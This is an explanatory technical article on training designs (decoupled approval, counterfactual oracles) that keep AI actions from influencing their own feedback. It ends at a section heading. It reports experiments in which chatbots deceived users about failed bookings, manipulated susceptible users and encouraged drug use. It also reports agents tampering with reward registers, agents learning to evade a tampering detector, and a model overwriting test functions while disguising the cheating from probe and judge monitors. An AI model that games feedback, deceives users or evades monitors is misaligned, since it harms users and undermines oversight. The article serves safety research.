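# Judging AI actions with feedback they cannot influence: decoupled, counterfactual and hindsight designs

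## Why a system trained on feedback may influence the people who give it

Developers can train an AI system on human feedback when nobody can write its goal down as a formula. People judge what the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system to do more of what they judged well. The *evaluator* is the person who judges, or a model standing in for that person. *Feedback* is any signal from an evaluator that changes how the system behaves later, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or a score out of ten. Training relies on feedback to measure how good an action was, so it goes wrong when the action can also change the feedback. Researchers have proposed several designs that try to judge each action only with feedback the action could not have influenced.

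*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a personal assistant. To make it useful, its developers regularly ask the user how satisfied she is and train the assistant to raise her rating. Helping her more would raise the rating, but so would making her easier to satisfy, for instance by leaving her with simpler tastes or a habit of giving high marks. Training would reinforce either behavior, because the algorithm receives the same number in both cases.

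A user whose feedback has been influenced may still be satisfied with the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her healthy and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health increases that more than urging her to eat well. The assistant therefore scores highest by ignoring her original request. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the request.

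### What the training rewards

The assistant learns by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by scores. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in a given situation; in a chatbot the policy is the language model itself and an action is a reply. The *reward* is the score an action receives. The *horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards count. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total

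$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward and $H$ the horizon. If $H$ is 1, only the immediate score matters. With a longer horizon, an action that scores badly now can still pay off by raising later scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's ratings, usually through a second model trained to predict them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the wider training loop for the company's own chatbot. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with a mix of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Such a loop reinforces a high-scoring response whether it deserved the score or got it by influencing the scorer.

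Uesato and colleagues model the feedback on action $a$ in situation $s$ as the evaluator's true judgment, $\delta(s,a)$, plus an offset $c$ that depends on the situation the action leads to. Training on the immediate score then favours the action with the largest $\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c]$. If the offsets are large compared with the differences in true judgment, training can favour an action that the evaluator thinks is poor.

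An *incentive* here means what a training procedure rewards, which can differ from what the trained system does. Uesato and colleagues note that tampering with feedback takes ability as well as incentive, so the absence of tampering by a weak system is poor evidence that a stronger system trained the same way won't tamper. A system may also keep a disposition that training no longer rewards.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

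*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find some of these incentives before training a system, by analyzing a *causal influence diagram*. This is a graph with no loops, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. One node is the system's decision, one or more are the utility (whatever training maximizes), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow into the decision comes from something the system can observe before it chooses.

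Three nodes are enough to diagram the assistant's case: its action, the user's state (her beliefs, moods and tastes) and her rating. One arrow runs directly from the action to the rating, because the same user will rate a better restaurant tip higher. A second path runs from the action to the user's state, and from there to the rating.

An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable exists when influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. The test imagines that the system could choose its effect on the variable separately from all its other effects, and asks whether that choice would matter. Formally, write $U$ for the total utility, $o$ for what the system observes, and $U_{X(d)}$ for the utility when the system acts as usual but $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other action $d$. There is such an incentive on $X$ if, whichever optimal policy the system follows,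 the swap changes the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X(d)} - U \mid o\right] \neq 0$$

In an invented example, frank advice is worth 6 points to the user and doesn't change her mood, while flattery is worth 3 but puts her in a mood that adds 5. Flattery therefore scores 8 and frank advice scores 6. If the reply were still flattering but her mood were the one frank advice would have left, the score would drop to 3. Five of flattery's 8 points come from its effect on her mood, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her mood.

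Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, the graph alone determines whether an instrumental control incentive on $X$ is possible. Some choice of numbers will produce the incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Their example is a recommender system that is scored on clicks. Posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain from posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably.

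The diagrams have limits that affect any work built on them. They don't measure how strong an incentive is, they require someone to know the true arrows, and they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. The definition of a control incentive also leaves out side effects. A system can change a user's opinions as a by-product of something else, and if no path leads from those opinions to its score, it has no control incentive under this definition.

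### Four kinds of influence

"The user's state" includes many things, and a design that protects one of them may leave another exposed. This reference therefore separates four kinds of influence, using its own categories, which differ from those in the papers.

*Signal tampering* changes the recorded feedback without changing what the evaluator thinks. In the simplest case, from Uesato and colleagues, the system presses a button that adds points to its score. *Belief influence* changes what the evaluator believes about an action or its consequences. For example, an assistant fails to book a table, reports that it succeeded, and gets a high rating. *Preference influence* changes what the evaluator wants, so that she rates the same outcome differently, as with Alice and her fast food. Her case also raises the separate problem of which of her preferences to use when judging the system.

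In *multi-step influence*, an early action changes the conditions under which later actions are rated. Carroll and colleagues give a toy example in which a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. The system breaks even over two steps and is 100 ahead over three, and for any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is always to influence him. Bob's preferences also change, so the example involves both multi-step influence and preference change. Multi-step influence concerns when the gain arrives, and it can combine with any of the other kinds of influence.

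Shortening the horizon removes Bob's problem, but it doesn't remove the incentive to lie about a booking, because that lie is rewarded within a single step. Carroll and colleagues add that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

### An experiment with language models

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, and the incentive to influence those users did lead the chatbots to do so. The models are small and now old. Most runs used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been safety-trained and behaved almost entirely well at the start.

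The researchers built four settings with about 128,000 opening prompts in total. In the first, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drugs or theft. In the second, a user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The third has users who are undecided about trying something harmful, and the fourth has users with political opinions. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons. They repeated the cycle with the updated model until ratings levelled off.

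Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft. The booking assistant reported bookings that never happened, or questioned whether the user should book at all. With undecided users, the therapy chatbot left out the risks, because simulated users who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation higher.

Only some of these behaviors are influence of the four kinds. The false booking is belief influence, and nudging an undecided user to get better ratings later is multi-step influence. Agreeing with someone who already wants agreement exploits her poor judgment and need not change her, so shielding evaluators from influence does not solve that problem. Williams and colleagues call the whole range "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in the user.

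The result that drew most attention was that the chatbot learned to target susceptible users. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful validation, and gave those users traits that suggested gullibility. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and properly with nearly everyone else. In follow-up runs, where half the users were gameable, the distinguishing cue could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. When the two groups' opening messages came from identical starting points, the chatbot had to identify gameable users during the conversation and sometimes failed. Harmful behaviour appeared in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the team's own summary, suggests that the number of gameable examples may matter more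 than their share. If so, a large user base makes the problem worse, because even a tiny fraction of it supplies many examples.

Two attempted remedies did little. One was to mix standard safety data into the training set, up to 75% of the examples. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

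The other remedy used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, even though the veto model had access to the failed tool calls and explicit instructions that hiding an error counts as deception. In the therapy and political settings, the veto model caught most of the bad examples, yet the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers suggest that slightly worse replies kept outscoring slightly better ones among the borderline cases that passed, and that the chatbot extrapolated from these to more harmful behavior. If that is right, removing every plainly harmful example from a dataset is not enough to prevent harmful behavior.

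It is unclear how far these results apply to real people. Williams and colleagues say their simulated users were unrealistic in places, since the booking tool failed every time and harmful choices reliably led to good experiences. Conversations ran for one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to show more harm, so the experiment is weak evidence about influence that builds up over months. However, the pattern recurred in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The team also cites concurrent work by Jiaxin Wen and others, who found with human annotators that RLHF can lead a model to mislead the people checking its answers.

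In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the company's early assessment, not the result of a controlled test, but the incident is the closest counterpart to the 2024 experiment in a deployed system.

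According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy can persist in frontier systems and tends to rise with model size, which suggests a link to training on preferences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the exchange might distort a user's view of reality, value judgments or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, more often on personal subjects such as relationships. Conversations with more potential for distortion also received higher approval ratings. This correlation cannot show that training caused the behaviour, but it does suggest that training directly on real users' ratings would sometimes reward it.

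### Why more correction may not help

Continued training on new feedback corrects ordinary mistakes, because users mark down a bad habit and the next round removes it. But in the 2024 experiment, every round collected new feedback on the latest model, and the behaviour still got worse.

Corrections reach the system through the same channel it is influencing. A user who believes her table is booked has no reason to complain yet. In standard reinforcement learning, the system gets feedback only on the action it took, so if that action corrupts the feedback, Uesato and colleagues point out, the system never gets uncorrupted feedback on it. Collecting more ratings averages out random error, but not an error that the action itself creates each time. In the extreme case, where the feedback is always the same constant, the system can't learn anything from it. If the system has influenced the user's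 preferences, her corrections may be sincere and still push it in the wrong direction. For example, the later Alice would mark down an assistant that went back to refusing her fast food.

Developers can correct a system that influences its evaluators when some of the evidence is free of that influence. Before the GPT-4o release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI reversed that decision after two days of monitoring wider usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Nobody had arranged in advance for any of this evidence to be protected from the model's influence.

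Designs that use feedback the action cannot influence still can't block all of the action's effects on the user, because an assistant that affects nothing can't help anyone. The question for each design is therefore which variable it protects from the action's influence, and how.

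## Decoupled approval: rating an action other than the one taken

Decoupled approval keeps an action from affecting its own rating. The system takes one action, and the evaluator rates a different action the system could have taken in the same situation. If the action taken inflates the rating, the extra points go to the rated action, so training does not specifically reinforce the interference. Uesato and colleagues built a training algorithm on this principle, drawing on earlier work about what an evaluator should rate and how a system can learn from feedback it may have corrupted.

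### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if she thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Because her rating should reflect everything she expects to follow from the action, the agent doesn't need to add up later scores. Developers can train it myopically, crediting each action only with its own rating. That removes the incentive to influence Bob, because his higher ratings came only later.

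The drawback is that the overseer's judgment limits the agent's performance. In chess, the agent would make the moves she thinks are good and miss good moves she doesn't recognize.

Myopic training still rewards an action that immediately corrupts its own rating, such as pressing the button that adds points. But an overseer can also rate actions the agent did not take, and Uesato and colleagues base their method on this.

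### Why some limit on corruption is necessary

No training method can cope with every kind of corrupted feedback. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, made this precise. They started from a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward. They then added a corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ of a state into the reward the agent observes:

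$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making the sensor always read the maximum.

They measured failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where the true reward is $1-\dot R$ and the corruption function cancels the flip. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The robot can't tell whether the shower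 reading is wrong, or the shower reading is right and its reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

Uesato and colleagues summarize this result as showing that learning is impossible under arbitrary corruption. The theorem itself is a bound on regret, but it implies that any guarantee must assume something about the corruption.

Assuming that corruption is rare does not guarantee low regret. Everitt and colleagues also considered an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Even in an easy environment where at most two states are corrupt, this agent can end up with nearly the maximum possible regret. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its worst-case average regret is 0.99 out of 1. This happens because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the observed reward there is far too high (a "self-aggrandising" state), observations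 from other states cannot contradict it.

*Decoupled reinforcement learning* addresses corrupt rewards by letting an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the agent reads 0 for A and 1 for B from both states, the readings must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent reads A's reward only in A and B's only in B, so if it gets the same 0 and 1, the true rewards of A and B could still be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

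If at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or by taking the majority answer from more than $2q$ states, since most of those must be uncorrupted. For example, a robot could learn the reward for standing in the shower by asking someone in the kitchen what she thinks of it.

All this works only if the corruption depends on where the agent is when it gets the feedback, not on what the feedback is about. Everitt and colleagues think this assumption is natural for faulty sensors, but that mistaken human evaluations probably need different assumptions. Decoupled approval has the same weakness.

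### The corrupt feedback MDP

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, extended the model from rewards to feedback of any kind. A *corrupt feedback MDP* is the tuple

$$\mu = (\mathcal S, \mathcal A, \mathcal D, \mathcal K, p, f, r, \gamma, c)$$

Most of the model is an ordinary MDP: states $\mathcal S$, actions $\mathcal A$, a distribution $p$ over starting states, a transition rule $f$, a true reward $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets how much later rewards count. The model adds a set $\mathcal K$ of queries the agent can ask the evaluator, a set $\mathcal D$ of possible answers, and a corruption function $c$. The agent's designer separately chooses a feedback function $\delta$, which describes how the evaluator would answer each query if nothing interfered.

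At step $t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$. The evaluator's true answer is $\delta(S_t, K_t)$, but the agent receives

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c\big(S_{t+1}, K_t, \delta(S_t, K_t)\big)$$

The true answer depends on the situation before the action, but the corruption depends on the situation after it, so an action can alter the feedback that immediately follows. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the queried action is always the action taken ($K_t = A_t$), so an action that alters the feedback is itself rated by that altered feedback.

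For the personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to her idealized preferences before any manipulation. The corruption function $c$ covers the whole difference between those preferences and what she reports, including signal tampering, belief influence and preference influence. This simplifies the mathematics, but it assumes that someone can identify the idealized preferences.

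Uesato and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that corruption is *additive and query-independent*: $c(s,k,d) = d + c_s$. Each state adds a fixed number of points to the feedback, whatever the query. A button that adds ten points to every rating fits this assumption.

### The algorithm and its proof

The simpler of the two algorithms modifies *policy gradients*, a standard method that raises the probability of an action in proportion to the score it received. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Each round of training goes as follows.

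1. The agent observes the current state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy. It then makes a separate draw from the same policy to get a query $k$, which may or may not be the same action.
3. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
4. The evaluator rates $k$, and the agent receives $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
5. The algorithm updates the policy on the query alone: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

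Setting $k = a$ in step 2 turns this back into the ordinary algorithm trained on approval.

A slower procedure with the same benefit would have the agent describe each proposed action to a supervisor and wait for her rating before acting. Even an action that disables the rating system would first get an honest rating. Decoupled approval aims for this benefit without making the agent wait, so the supervisor can answer queries at her own pace.

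The proof takes three lines. The expected update is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The corruption $c_{s'}$ depends on the action and the gradient term depends on the query. Because the agent drew them independently, the expectation of their product splits in two:

$$\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

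The last factor is zero. Probabilities always sum to 1, so

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

What remains is exactly the update the agent would get from uncorrupted approval.

The evaluator doesn't need to recognize tampering or even know that it is possible, which matters if the system may find ways to tamper that nobody has thought of. However, the proof is only about the average update. Each individual update still includes the corruption, so tampering makes training noisier. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a large neural network will end up at the best policy, since even uncorrupted training doesn't guarantee that.

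### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two actions, "work", which deserves an approval of 1, and "tamper", which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent tampers. The table gives the average score recorded for each action during training.

| Action rated | Coupled approval | Decoupled approval | Decoupled, but tampering raises only its own rating |
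|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 10p | 1 |
| Tamper | 10 | 10p | 10p |
| Advantage of work | −9 | 1 | 1 − 10p |

With coupled queries, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1, so training favours tampering. With decoupled queries, the agent is equally likely to be tampering whether the evaluator is rating "work" or "tamper", so both ratings rise by $10p$ on average and work keeps its advantage of 1 for any $p$.

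The last column drops the assumption that corruption is independent of the query. Tampering now adds 10 only when the evaluator is rating tampering. Work always scores 1 and tampering scores $10p$ on average, so training reinforces tampering once $p$ exceeds 0.1. An agent that initially tampers 5% of the time would tend to stop, but one that initially chooses at random would tend to tamper more and more, since each increase in $p$ also increases the reward for tampering.

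Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and say their assumption about corruption is probably too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a weaker guarantee would hold if the agent rarely selects these actions, but leave the proof to future work. In the example, the threshold tampering rate is the true approval gap divided by the size of the boost. If tampering added 1,000 points instead of 10, a rate above one in a thousand would be enough, so the threshold falls as the system gets better at influencing its ratings.

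The effect of influencing people usually depends on which action they are asked to rate. A button adds points to every rating, but an assistant that persuades Alice that fast food is fine raises her ratings of fast food and perhaps lowers her ratings of salad. If she also comes to approve of the persuasion, the persuasion is self-aggrandizing and the threshold applies. If she doesn't, decoupled training won't reinforce the persuasion, but the assistant will still learn from her altered ratings and shift towards offering fast food.

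### A hidden way for tampering to pay

Drawing the two actions independently can fail even when corruption is query-independent. Uesato and colleagues found this with their second algorithm, which adapts *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's score and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

The problem is that the policy determines how both the action taken and the action queried are drawn, and it changes during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent from the worked example tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second, with queries in the same proportions. On average, "work" scores 10 and "tamper" scores 9 in the first half, and they score 2 and 1 in the second, so work is ahead by 1 in both halves. But most queries about tampering come in the first half, when scores are high, and most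 queries about work come in the second, when scores are low. Over the whole of training, tampering therefore averages 8.2 and work averages 2.8.

The fix is to give an update more weight when its query was unlikely. Both halves then count equally for both actions, and the averages become 6 for work and 5 for tampering, so work leads by 1 again. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times on the two-action problem, from random starting estimates. The agent favoured work more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none with coupled queries. A developer could easily leave out the correction and still believe that the system was decoupled.

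Another experiment used 1,000 small random problems with ten states and four actions each. A run counted as a success if the agent earned at least 80% of the true reward that its approver did. The decoupled policy-gradient agent succeeded in every run, and the coupled one in 35%.

### The Unlock Door experiment

REALab, Kumar and colleagues' platform, tests the same idea in a simulated 3D world where physical objects encode the feedback. A *register* consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis encodes a number, such as the current reward or rating. The agent learns only from the numbers it reads off these registers, but it can also push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every reading from then on.

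In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points sits behind a door that the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number written to the register and the number read from it ever differed by more than 10.

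The approval ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true reward. The network was not designed to penalize tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
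| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward that the agent cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

These figures are averages over two training runs, each measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20% across three runs.

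The standard agent went straight to the registers and ignored the apples. The secure agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough minimum for accidental damage. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the registers working, so comparisons with a baseline like this one are more informative than the raw rates.

Most of the reduction in tampering came from switching from reward to myopic approval, which cut it from 78% to between 18% and 26% before decoupling was added. This comparison favors approval, because the approval agents got step-by-step advice from a network that could already do the task. Coupled approval agents mostly gathered apples and tampered when their route happened to take them next to a register. They didn't seek out registers, because myopic training gives no credit for setting up a later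 opportunity.

Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering, and in the policy-gradient version it removed all tampering above the floor. That version's return rose only from 13.4 to 13.7, a small change given that returns could differ by nearly 1 between runs. The Q-learning version's return rose more, from 9.5 to 11.9.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling did not reduce tampering. The researchers had trained the approving network to penalize tampering, and every approval agent, coupled or not, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. Decoupling raised the Q-learning agent's return from 10.0 to 13.4, although the coupled version's return varied more between runs than the other agents' returns. The policy-gradient agent's return fell slightly, from 14.4 to 13.7. Decoupling seems to protect against tampering most when the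 evaluator misses the tampering and the agent encounters the chance to tamper in the course of doing the task well.

Uesato and colleagues note that the proof's assumption may not hold exactly in REALab, so the results are some evidence that the method tolerates modest violations of it. They are much weaker evidence about people. Kumar and colleagues intend the registers to represent human evaluators too, with a moved block standing for a changed preference, but moving a block doesn't persuade the evaluator to approve of moving blocks.

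### Penalizing tampering instead

A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and penalize it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled episodes to estimate the probability of tampering. They subtracted a penalty based on that estimate and ended the episode whenever it passed 50%. Before this, they tested the detector on a standard agent held out from its training, and it missed none of the episodes with tampering. When they added it to the agent with secure reward, tampering fell from 6% to 2%.

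The standard agent trained against the detector still tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than without the detector, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. Training still rewarded tampering that the detector missed, and the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time instead of moving one block a long way. In 46% of all episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. Evasion took longer to appear than ordinary tampering, so a developer who stopped checking early might have concluded that the penalty worked.

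Recent experiments with language models have had similar results. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems where it could get full marks through signal tampering, by overwriting the function that tests its code. Across ten runs for each set-up, most of the models trained with a simple penalty from a monitor still learned to cheat, whether the monitor was a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) or a much larger language model acting as a judge.

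The model evaded each monitor differently. Against the probe, it first found kinds of cheating that the probe already missed, and later shifted its internal activations so that the probe scored them lower. Against the judge, it made the cheating look more innocent. With the judge, 29% of cheating answers included blocks of explanation after the code, up from 5% without a monitor, and 21% included printed test cases with labels, also up from 5%.

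Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that had access to the truth but gave wrong answers at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Random errors leave the model no pattern to exploit. Decoupled approval is similar in that it leaves the errors in place but makes them independent of the action being scored in training.

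Penalties can still help, though. Wong and colleagues used their findings to design better monitors for a medical chatbot and a biography writer, and some of these monitors held cheating to the level seen before training. They also found that monitors that intervened more strongly suppressed more cheating but were more likely to lead the model to evade detection. Uesato and colleagues see detection and decoupling as complements, since penalties discourage the tampering that is detected and decoupling avoids rewarding tampering that is missed.

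### What it costs

Decoupled approval needs an evaluator who can accurately predict an action's consequences. The experiments avoided this difficulty by using a network trained on the true reward as the evaluator. A human evaluator would have to predict the consequences herself, as she would under MONA.

Her task is also harder than in ordinary training, because she rates an action that nobody took. If the agent turns left and she has to rate turning right, she must imagine what would have happened. She must also account for what this agent would do next. The approval network in the experiments roughly estimated how well things would go if the agent behaved ideally afterwards. Such an estimate would be too high for a beginner driver merging onto a motorway, for example. Uesato and colleagues say approval should ideally track the agent's current skill, but the ratings would then have to change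 throughout training, which may not come naturally to people.

People can rate larger actions, such as an instruction to go somewhere, more easily than individual motor commands. But one large action can contain an entire tampering plan. Myopic training doesn't protect against this, because the agent benefits from the plan within a single step. Decoupling is therefore most needed for the actions that people find easiest to rate.

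The number of ratings is also a problem. The agents ran for roughly 100 million steps, although many stopped improving much earlier. A person giving one rating per second would need more than three years without a break to rate every step. Other approval-based methods have learned Atari bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, which suggests that far fewer ratings could be enough, but in those methods people rated what the agent actually did.

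### Applying it to language models

Uesato and colleagues tested agents, not language models, in simulated rooms and small abstract problems. In a version for chatbots, the model would write two replies to the same prompt, the user would receive one of them, and an evaluator would rate the other.

The evaluator has to read a reply to rate it, and a reply influences people when they read it. If the assistant failed to book a table and the evaluator can't see the error, she will rate "Your table is booked" highly even if the assistant never sends that message. The query causes this corruption, which the proof assumes can't happen, so drawing a separate action doesn't prevent it.

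The method works better when people can read a description of an action without causing its effects. For example, an evaluator can read a command that would overwrite a test file and give it a low rating, and the file stays intact as long as she doesn't run the command. Answers that mainly affect their reader need a different protection, which counterfactual oracles provide by training only on answers that nobody has read.

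## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only the answers nobody read

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Its answers still affect the world because people act on them, and a capable oracle might persuade its users to give it more control. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads. They made the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would get the oracle released, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward.

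Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows.

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity $F$, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer $o$.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an *erasure*, written $E$.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle's turn ends at once with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
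4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, looks up $F$ in a source that the developers chose in advance, and scores the answer.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. A common choice is the negative squared error, $-(F-o)^2$. Because read answers earn nothing, the oracle's expected reward is

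$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\left[S(F,o) \mid E\right]$$

and the answer that maximizes it is $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody sees the answer. Under an erasure the answer can't affect $F$, so $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E, o] = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$ for every $o$. An answer that would get the oracle released is worthless to it, since people only read answers whose reward is already fixed at zero.

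Unlike decoupled approval, which tolerates corrupted feedback, this design keeps the scored answer from anyone who could change the outcome.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, the chance of a run is 10% if nobody reads a forecast or if the newspaper prints a forecast of 10%, and 90% if it prints a forecast of 90%.

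If the forecast is $p$ and the real chance is $q$, the expected squared error is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Chance of a run once people read it | Expected error if people read it | Expected error if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Both forecasts are *self-confirming*, meaning that each is accurate once the newspaper prints it. Ordinary accuracy scoring therefore gives the system no reason to prefer the forecast that lets the bank survive. Counterfactual scoring favours the 10% forecast, because a 90% forecast that nobody reads causes no panic and turns out to be wrong.

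The problem is worse in the original example than in this tie. The chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming. With squared error, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the total error is smaller than at 10% or 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-confirming. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward an expert for manipulating the outcome.

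Some training methods avoid the 100% forecast. A system that repeatedly adjusts its forecast towards the latest outcome, treating each outcome as unaffected by the forecast, ends up at or near a self-confirming forecast, which could be either 10% or 90% depending on where training starts.

Counterfactual scoring doesn't favor the better outcome either. If a run on the bank were 90% likely without any forecast, the oracle would answer 90%, even if printing 10% would have calmed everyone. The oracle's answers still influence people, but training no longer selects answers for that influence.

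### An accurate answer about a world without the answer

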